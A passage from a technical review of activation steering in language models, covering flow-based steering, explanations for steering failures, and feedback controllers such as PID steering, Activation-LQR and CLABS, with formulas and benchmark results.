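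Steering can work even when it pushes activations outside their normal region. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested steering on changing verbs to the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and the vector was meant to restore the correct task. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for shuffled and correct examples. They produced 54 and 82 per cent of the effect of replacing the activations at that layer and every later one with those from the correct examples. Pushes of natural size did very little. The researchers had chosen settings where steering worked well, so the result doesn't show how often such large pushes succeed.

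### A different push for each token

Flow-based steering replaces the fixed vector with a trained network. In Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, the network receives the current activations and a description of the desired concept in words, and it computes a push for each token in several small steps. Starting from the original activation $h_0 = h$, each step gives

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

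Here $v_\theta$ is the trained network, $c$ is the description, $N$ is the number of steps and $T$ sets the overall strength. All $N$ steps happen at one layer within one generation step. If $v_\theta$ always returned the same vector, the method would reduce to ordinary steering.

The total pushes at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. If all the pushes were equally long, the best single vector would capture about 29 per cent of their squared length. Pushes at neighbouring tokens were more alike.

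Jin and colleagues tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model scores each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one of them makes it zero. For concepts used in training, the scores were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
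| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.025 | 1.185 |

For new concepts, flow-based steering scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model, it scored 1.113, slightly above prompting's 1.091.

The network may outperform a fixed vector for several reasons. The version for the smaller model has 97.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 2,304 numbers in a steering vector, and it learned from complete example texts covering about 16,000 concepts. Computing the push in several steps also helps, since using one step instead of three lowered the score for new concepts from 1.015 to 0.837. Preventing the network from combining information across tokens had a smaller effect, lowering the score to 0.969.

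Forcing the network to use the same push at every token would directly test whether the variation is necessary, but neither change did this. A low cosine could also arise because training doesn't constrain parts of the push that have little effect on the text.

### Four explanations for the failures

The four leading explanations overlap, but each makes at least one prediction that the others do not:

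| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| The vector is poorly estimated | Better training examples remove the failures, and one fixed vector is enough. |
| The activations lie on a curve | Failures depend on the input's position on the curve and the distance of the push, and following the curve removes them. |
| The response depends on the current state | Even a small push along a well-estimated direction has uneven effects, which the activation before steering predicts. |
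| The behaviour has no single direction | Inputs fall into groups, and each group needs its own vector. |

Random error in estimating the steering vector is probably small. Braun found that vectors computed from 150 pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs, although the 500 included the 150, which raises the cosine. A separate calculation gives a cosine of about 0.97 between a vector computed from 250 pairs and the one that unlimited data would give, assuming that the activation differences of individual pairs have an average cosine of 0.25 with the vector.

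Systematic error is harder to exclude, because more examples of the same kind would not remove it. The letter bias could be one such error. One could test this by removing the "A"-versus-"B" direction from the steering vector and counting the failures again. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that steering depends strongly on which activations the vector is built from. But Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that, although the resulting vectors differed greatly, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, each moved between 29 and 43 per cent of the test questions the wrong way. Changing the training prompts alone therefore did not solve the problem.

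**Curved geometry.** There is strong evidence that models represent ordered concepts, such as weekdays and numbers, along curves. The Friday example shows how curvature could cause steering to have the opposite of its intended effect. But for traits such as short-sightedness, none of these studies fitted a curve and tested whether following it makes steering backfire on fewer questions.

**Dependence on the current state.** Earlier, we wrote the effect of a weak push as $c\,a(h)$, where the slope $a(h)$ can differ between inputs and even change sign. Two results fit this description. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector that had opposite effects on questions about chakras before and after a conversation about them.

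The explanation needs a more direct test, because any uneven effect can be described as a dependence on the state. If $y$ is the logit difference, then

$$a(h) = \nabla_h y \cdot v,$$

where $\nabla_h y$ lists how fast $y$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. One backward pass through the network computes this for any question. If the sign of $a(h)$ predicted which questions move the wrong way at full strength, the failures would already be present for very small pushes. If it did not, they would arise from curvature in the response as the push grows. A further test would be to predict $a(h)$ for new questions from their unsteered activations alone.

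**There may be no single steering direction for a dataset.** The slopes in some datasets form two clusters, which suggests that the questions may need two different vectors, but letter bias would also produce two clusters. Low directional agreement is also ambiguous. *IDEEA* (2026) proposes a method based on this explanation. The method groups the positive and negative training activations into clusters, pairs the clusters and computes a vector for each pair. For a new input, it uses either the nearest cluster's vector or the vector best aligned with the current activation. Such a method would support the explanation only if it reduced backward steering more than random clusters did and its clusters reflected more than the answer letter.

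The failures also depend on the combination of vector and input. Datasets that were hard to steer with one of Braun's seven vectors were usually hard to steer with the others, but the vectors' effects on individual questions were much less consistent, and some were negatively correlated. This rules out a fixed set of questions that fail with every vector, and is consistent with the formula for $a(h)$, which depends on both the activation and the vector.

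Letter bias and state-dependent responses are currently the best explanations for the multiple-choice results. Letter bias has direct support but leaves much of the variation unexplained in many datasets. State dependence could account for the rest, but so far it mainly describes that variation rather than explaining it.

### How much is left for dynamics to explain?

None of these explanations requires a model of how activations change from one generated token to the next. In their experiments, Tan and colleagues added the vector at layer 13 of the last prompt token and read the logits at the end of the same pass, with only the remaining 19 of Llama's 32 layers in between. The model had not generated any tokens yet, so linear dynamics across generation steps could not have caused the differences between questions.

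A linear model of the layers might describe these differences, but only if its matrices varied with the input. If the matrices were fixed, only the final rescaling and the choice of answer tokens could make the steering vector's effect differ between inputs.

Dynamics could matter after the first token. If steering has the opposite of its intended effect at the first token, it might still work as intended after 50 tokens, or the wrong first token might set the direction of the whole answer. An experimenter could measure the initial slope $a(h)$, let the model write several hundred tokens and check how well the slope predicts the behaviour of the finished text. A linear model of the dynamics would be useful if it predicted that behaviour better than the initial slope does.

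Steering can also work well on longer texts without such a model. Jin and colleagues scored complete responses, and their network computes each push from the current and earlier activations without forecasting later ones. The network may still account for later effects indirectly, because it was trained to produce pushes that made the rest of the example text more likely.

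## Do controllers built on linear models steer more reliably?

Controllers that use measured activations to decide how much to change them can steer a language model with less damage to its text than adding a fixed vector at every token. Linear models of the activations seem to account for only a small part of this benefit. One controller uses a linear model to choose its changes, but simpler feedback outperforms it on some language models. Other controllers use a linear model only to analyse whether they are stable.

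A feedback controller measures a quantity and corrects it based on how far it is from a target. Suppose steering should bring the reading along a concept direction to 10. A fixed vector that adds 4 turns a reading of 6 into 10, but it also turns 9 into 13 and 2 into 6. A feedback controller would add 4, 1 and 8 respectively, and it doesn't need a model of the system to do so. A model becomes useful when a correction has later effects, because the controller can use it to allow for them in advance.

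Some controllers work through the layers within one generation step. Examples are PID steering, introduced in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), and Activation-LQR, introduced by Skifstad and colleagues. Others work across steps. CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering), by Eshraghi and colleagues, turns steering on or off at each token. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts steering while a robot arm moves.

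| Method | Where it acts | What it measures while running | Use of a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID steering | Through the layers | Nothing | Stability analysis |
| Activation-LQR | Through the layers, again at each token | Concept reading at every layer | Choosing the pushes |
| CLABS | Across tokens | Concept reading at one layer | Stability analysis |
| Robot controllers | Across time steps | Height or speed of the arm | None |

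### PID steering

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a correction formula common in industrial control. At layer $k$, Nguyen and colleagues define the error $r_k$ as the average activation over prompts with the wanted property minus the average over prompts without it. The push is

$$u_k = K_p\,r_k + K_i\sum_{j<k} r_j + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1}),$$

where the three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are fixed numbers. The first term is the ordinary mean-difference vector. The second adds up the errors at lower layers, so a persistent error draws a growing correction. The third weakens the push when the error is already shrinking. If the errors along some direction are 2, 3 and 2.5 at the first three layers, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third push is 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.025 = 2.975.

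Nguyen and colleagues calculate the vectors in advance on training prompts, working from the bottom layer upwards. They apply the pushes chosen for lower layers before measuring the error at the next one. The vectors then stay the same for every new prompt, so the method is effectively open-loop during generation, as Skifstad and colleagues point out.

The stability analysis replaces each layer with $\bar A_k$, its Jacobian averaged over prompts:

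$$r_{k+1} = \bar A_k\,(r_k - u_k) + w_k.$$

The disturbance $w_k$ represents differences between prompts. A scalar example shows why the integral term helps. Let $\bar A = 1$ and $w = 0.2$ at every layer. With $K_p = 0.5$ alone, each layer halves the error and then adds 0.2, so the error settles at 0.4. With an integral term added, the sum of past errors grows until the steering push cancels the disturbance, and the error goes to zero.

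Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If no $\bar A_k$ stretches a vector by more than a factor $M$, a sufficient condition for stability with the first two terms is

$$M\,|1-K_p| + M K_i < 1.$$

The integral term can then cancel the part of the disturbance that pushes can reach. It can also make the error overshoot zero, but the derivative term reduces the first overshoot. This pattern appeared in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

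They tested whether the extra terms reduce toxicity on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that often lead to offensive continuations. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic:

| Mean-difference vectors | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Calculated separately at each layer | 1.12 | 1.78 |
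| Calculated in order, allowing for lower pushes | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| The same, with PID terms | 0.51 | 0.72 |

In both models, calculating the vectors in order made a larger difference than adding the PID terms. The differences between the last two rows are about as large as the variation between runs. The integral term may also help simply because it lengthens the pushes, as it would whenever the errors at successive layers point in similar directions. Comparing the methods at equal push length would settle this.

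Skifstad and colleagues also found no consistent advantage from the PID terms when they ran the same methods as baselines. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity was 0.86 per cent with the terms and 0.50 per cent without them. In Llama-3-8B the two rates were almost equal, and in Qwen-2.5-14B both methods were slightly worse than no steering. Results for a competitor's method depend on how well the experimenters tuned it, but a robust advantage should still appear when another group runs the comparison.

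### Activation-LQR

Activation-LQR measures the activation during generation and uses a linear model to calculate how to correct it. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s, finds the sequence of corrections that minimises a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the target and the squared sizes of the corrections.

Suppose an activation deviates from its target by 1, the first layer leaves deviations unchanged, and the second doubles them. The controller can push after each layer. If the pushes are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the final deviation is

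$$2(1+u_1) + u_2.$$

Without pushes, the final deviation is 2. Minimizing the sum of the squares of the final deviation and the two pushes gives $u_1 = -2/3$ and $u_2 = -1/3$, which leaves a deviation of 1/3. The first push is larger because the second layer doubles its effect. A controller that reacts only to the current error cannot account for this doubling.

For a real language model, Skifstad and colleagues proceed as follows:

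1. At each layer $k$, compute the mean difference between positive and negative examples. Let $\mu_k$ be its length and $v_k$ the vector of length 1 in the same direction.
2. Set the target reading to $\lambda\mu_k$, where the user chooses the strength $\lambda$.
3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average activation of the positive examples.
4. Work backwards from the last layer to find the LQR gain matrices $K_k$.
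5. During generation, measure the activation $z_k$ of the newest token and add

$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k\cdot z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The product $K_k v_k$ is fixed at each layer, so the controller always pushes in the same direction there, and only the strength of the push depends on the measurement. The linear model determines this direction and how strongly the controller responds to a given shortfall. The model describes only how activations change from layer to layer, although the controller measures and corrects again at each token.

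Reusing the same gains for every prompt assumes that a layer's Jacobian changes little from one activation to another. Skifstad and colleagues sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of their strongest output directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in between. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

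The score compares the directions and strengths of outputs, but not which inputs produce them. For example, one matrix might double the first coordinate and discard the second, while another discards the first coordinate, doubles the second and moves it into first place. Their score is 1, yet a push of (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) under the first matrix and (0, 0) under the second. Real layers copy their input forward, which rules out such an extreme case, but a high score alone does not show that a push would have the same effect on every prompt.

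A good test of the linear model is to remove it and keep everything else. Skifstad and colleagues did this with a PID controller that tracks the same targets and measures activations during generation. On ordinary toxicity prompts, with each method tuned separately, Activation-LQR left fewer toxic continuations (in per cent):

| Model | No steering | Feedback without the linear model | Activation-LQR |
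|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

A second experiment used only highly toxic prompts and varied $\lambda$. At equal $\lambda$, the simpler controller cut toxicity more. In Llama-3-8B with $\lambda = 1$, it left 2.7 per cent of texts toxic, compared with 13.2 per cent for Activation-LQR. It also made the text repetitive at lower values of $\lambda$. A fairer comparison therefore looks at settings that leave similar amounts of toxicity. The second number in each cell is the share of word pairs that are distinct, which falls when text becomes repetitive:

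| Model | Feedback without the linear model | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7% toxic, 0.54 | 1.3% toxic, 0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.7% toxic, 0.58 | 4.2% toxic, 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% toxic, 0.67 | 0% toxic, 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% toxic, 0.58 | 1.0% toxic, 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0% toxic, 0.63 | 1.5% toxic, 0.56 |

Activation-LQR combines low toxicity and varied text better in the Llama and Qwen models shown here, while the simpler controller does better in both Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the simpler controller gave more varied text when both methods left about 7 per cent of texts toxic, but Activation-LQR gave more varied text when both left about 1 per cent toxic. The linear model therefore helps in some cases, especially with demanding targets, but feedback alone achieves much of the effect.

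Activation-LQR had a clearer advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. In Qwen-2.5-14B, it rose from 53.2 per cent to 61.5 with simple feedback and 76.3 with Activation-LQR. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 78.8 per cent to 75.9 with simple feedback and 71.7 with Activation-LQR, so part of Activation-LQR's advantage may come from steering more strongly.

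A given $\lambda$ does not produce a predictable amount of a concept either. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at the same time with $\lambda = 1$, football appeared in 61 per cent of the stories and church in 18 per cent. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the figures were 90 and 62 per cent. Raising $\lambda$ increased both concepts, but a user would have to calibrate it separately for each one.

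### Pushing only past a limit

An older kind of controller leaves most activations alone and corrects only those that cross a boundary. Cheng and Amo Alonso introduced one in 2024 under the name Linear Semantic Control, or LiSeCo. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, LiSeCo uses a closed formula to project activations into a safe region at each generation step. The simplest such region is the set of activations whose reading $w\cdot h$ is at most $b$, where $w$ has length 1. An activation inside it stays as it is, and one outside it moves the shortest distance back:

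$$h' = h - (w\cdot h - b)\,w.$$

With a limit of 3, a reading of 2 remains 2 and a reading of 5 becomes 3. This guarantees that the reading is within the limit at the moment of correction, but not how the corrected activation will affect later layers or tokens. Nguyen and colleagues note that the method leaves long-term stability an open question, and Skifstad and colleagues add that it corrects each layer separately.

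Lu and others (2026) apply activation capping along a direction called the Assistant Axis. This method also depends on the current state, because it changes an activation only when its value along that axis passes a set limit. Neither capping nor projection requires a model of how activations change over time.

### CLABS: deciding when to push

CLABS keeps the steering vector and its strength fixed and controls only which tokens are steered. The user sets a budget for steered tokens, such as half of all generated tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues build the steering vector by adding together ten vectors from a sparse autoencoder. They choose the ten whose use increases most from neutral texts to texts with the target property.

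At every token, the software reads the activation's alignment with the wanted direction at layer 16. It subtracts the average alignment from a calibration set and divides by the standard deviation. The result, $\hat s_t$, is 0 for a typical token and 1 for a token one standard deviation more aligned. The shortfall from the target $s^*$ is

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t,$$

and a running average keeps track of recent shortfalls:

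$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\,e_t.$$

Eshraghi and colleagues call this a leaky integral because old shortfalls gradually fade from it. With their setting of $\beta = 0.2$, it covers roughly the last five tokens. The probability of pushing the current token is

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The gains are $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = 0.2$, and the target is $s^* = 0.75$. The researchers adjust the base rate $p_0$ until the share of pushed tokens matches the budget.

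For example, suppose $p_0 = 0.2$ and the previous running average and current alignment are both 0.5. The shortfall is 0.25, the running average becomes 0.45, and the software pushes with probability 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.54. If the next token has an alignment of 1.05, which is above the target, the running average falls to 0.30 and the formula gives −0.04, so the software does not push.

The stability analysis uses the one-variable persistence model, in which a share $\varphi$ of the alignment carries over to the next token and a push adds $g$. Substituting the CLABS rule gives

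$$e_{t+1} = (\varphi - g\kappa_p)\,e_t - g\kappa_i\,\bar e_t + \text{constant} + \text{noise}.$$

Writing $a = \varphi - g\kappa_p$, Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the average error settles down if

$$0 \le a < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+a)}{\beta}.$$

The first part keeps the immediate correction from reversing the sign of the error. The second limits the response to past errors. With the published gains, the second part holds for any $g$ below 45, so the condition amounts to $g \le \varphi$. This condition is stricter than necessary, since for $\varphi = 0.8$ the equations remain stable until $g$ reaches about 1.76.

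When $\varphi = 0.8$, $g = 0.5$, $p_0 = 0.1$ and unsteered alignment averages zero, the alignment settles at an average of 0.625, ignoring the cut-offs at 0 and 1. This is 0.125 short of the target, and the software pushes 25 per cent of tokens. Without the running average, the shortfall would be 0.143. The running average reduces the remaining error but cannot remove it, because its memory is limited.

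### Why choosing tokens helps

The linear response model predicts that average alignment does not depend on which tokens are pushed. In the example, pushing a random 25 per cent of tokens would also give 0.625, since every push adds the same $g$. Feedback would only make the alignment steadier. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge that any allocation would give the same average if all pushes were equally effective.

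The choice of which tokens to push mattered most when few were pushed. The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity or to make text fearful or sad, and measured the change in a classifier's score. At the smallest budgets, CLABS and a simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), had two to three times the effect of pushing tokens at random or where the model was uncertain about the next token. CFP pushes the least-aligned tokens and keeps no memory. On the two emotion targets, pushing about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of pushing every token. The differences between methods shrank as budgets grew.

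The quality of the text shows how much of the benefit comes from pushing less often. Eshraghi and colleagues steered both models away from toxicity while they answered ordinary instructions, and measured the perplexity of the answers. Higher perplexity indicates less fluent text:

| Tokens pushed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| All | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 27.8 |
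| Half, the least aligned (CFP) | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 22.3 |

Steering every token in Gemma raised perplexity by 18.2. Steering a random half of the tokens instead avoided 11.0 of that increase, and choosing the least-aligned half avoided another 5.7. The memory and feedback in CLABS avoided a further 0.6. The proportions are similar in Llama.

An ablation on Gemma tested the parts of the rule separately, with a push budget of half the tokens. A constant push probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. The reduction was 0.15 with only the running average, 0.21 with only the current shortfall, and 0.24 with both. Results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 across three random seeds, so the benefit of including the running average is small and somewhat uncertain.

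The least-aligned tokens may respond more partly because of how the software limits steering. After each push, it keeps the reading along the steering vector between 0 and 40. When steering Gemma towards fear, the push has strength 30. A token with a reading of 5 moves to 35 and receives the full push, but one with a reading of 25 stops at 40 instead of reaching 55, so it receives only half. The software also rescales each activation to its original length, which changes these numbers but not the overall pattern. Two methods with the same number of pushes may therefore apply different total amounts of steering. Comparing them at the same total amount would show how much the choice of tokens adds.

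Better allocation of steering across tokens did not remove the side effects of every target. When the target was lower toxicity, a language model acting as judge preferred Gemma's CLABS-steered answers to its unsteered ones in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for steering every token. When the target was fear, the figures were 45 and 38 per cent, so steering usually made the answers worse, even when CLABS chose which half of the tokens to steer.

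### Feedback in a robot model

A controller can measure a robot's behaviour directly. Babu and colleagues steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's next movement as tokens. They found ten units in its MLPs whose outputs favour words such as "up" and "forward". At every time step, a PID controller compared the arm's height or speed with a target and set those units' activations to a value between 0 and 20. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, set each unit separately and also received a reward for completing the task.

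The model processes each new image independently, so an earlier push affects later steps only through the position of the arm and the objects around it. Neither controller contains a linear model of activations.

On four groups of simulated tasks called LIBERO, the unsteered robot succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time. Fixing the ten units at 20 reduced this to 27.4 per cent when the aim was greater height and 1.8 per cent when the aim was greater speed. For height and speed respectively, the success rates were 71.0 and 72.5 per cent with the PID controller, and 73.9 and 76.1 per cent with the learned controller.

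The controllers preserved success on these tasks but barely changed the robot's movement. Averaged over the four groups, the arm moved at 14.24 centimetres per second without steering and 14.26 with the PID controller, against a target of 30. Average height also stayed almost the same. On BridgeData V2, another set of tasks, speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 with PID and 21.4 with the learned controller, and the success rate rose too. These results provide some evidence that feedback can steer a robot without making it fail its tasks, but the high success rates on LIBERO mostly reflect weak steering.

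### What the proofs guarantee

A stability proof for a linear model applies to a language model only to the extent that the linear equations describe its activations. The proofs for PID steering, Activation-LQR and CLABS depend on different simplifications.

The proof for PID steering concerns the average error over many prompts, which can be zero even when the errors on individual prompts are large. For example, if the error is 1 on one prompt and -1 on another, the average is zero but both prompts miss the target. Steering vectors often move some inputs the wrong way, so the average is a poor measure of reliability.

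The bound for Activation-LQR accounts for nonlinearity by allowing the linear approximation's error at each layer to be as large as $\tfrac12 L_k$ times the squared deviation, where $L_k$ measures curvature. Skifstad and colleagues estimated $L_k$ from sampled runs, and ten test runs stayed within the resulting bound, but a prompt with greater curvature than any in the sample could exceed it. The bound also became looser on Japanese and adversarial prompts, although the actual errors remained stable. The theorem also doesn't fully match the steering rule, because it describes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from an average activation, while the rule measures only the reading along $v_k$.

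For CLABS, the theorem assumes that the push probability never reaches 0 or 1. With $\kappa_p = 1$, a change in alignment of one standard deviation is enough to move the probability from one limit to the other. If alignment is normally distributed and varies as much with steering as without it, the probability can lie between the limits on at most about 38 per cent of tokens. On the remaining tokens, the software either always pushes or never does, and the linear equations do not apply.

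Eshraghi and colleagues also report no estimate of $\varphi$ or $g$ for either language model, so we don't know whether the stability condition holds. Because a push can change the next reading only by changing the next token, $g$ may be close to zero. The condition would then hold easily, but the controller would have almost no influence over the alignment it is supposed to regulate. Eshraghi and colleagues describe the theorem as a certificate for the linear approximation and do not claim a worst-case guarantee for text generation.

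Even a stable alignment can vary considerably. In the example with $\varphi = 0.8$ and $g = 0.5$, if unsteered alignment has a standard deviation of 1, the theorem allows a standard deviation of up to 0.68 around the settled average of 0.625. Many tokens would fall well short of the target. Alignment is also only a measurement of the network's internal activations, and none of the theorems covers how it relates to whether a text is toxic, fearful or true.

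None of these controllers fits a Koopman model to activations across tokens and uses it to plan pushes. Eshraghi and colleagues' experiments would be a convenient starting point, because their random-pushing baseline supplies the kind of data needed to estimate a push's effect. One could fit $\varphi$ and $g$, or a larger model with several observables, to part of those runs and check the model's free-running predictions on the rest. A controller that planned with the fitted model could then be compared with CLABS and CFP, using the same number of pushes and the same total push size.
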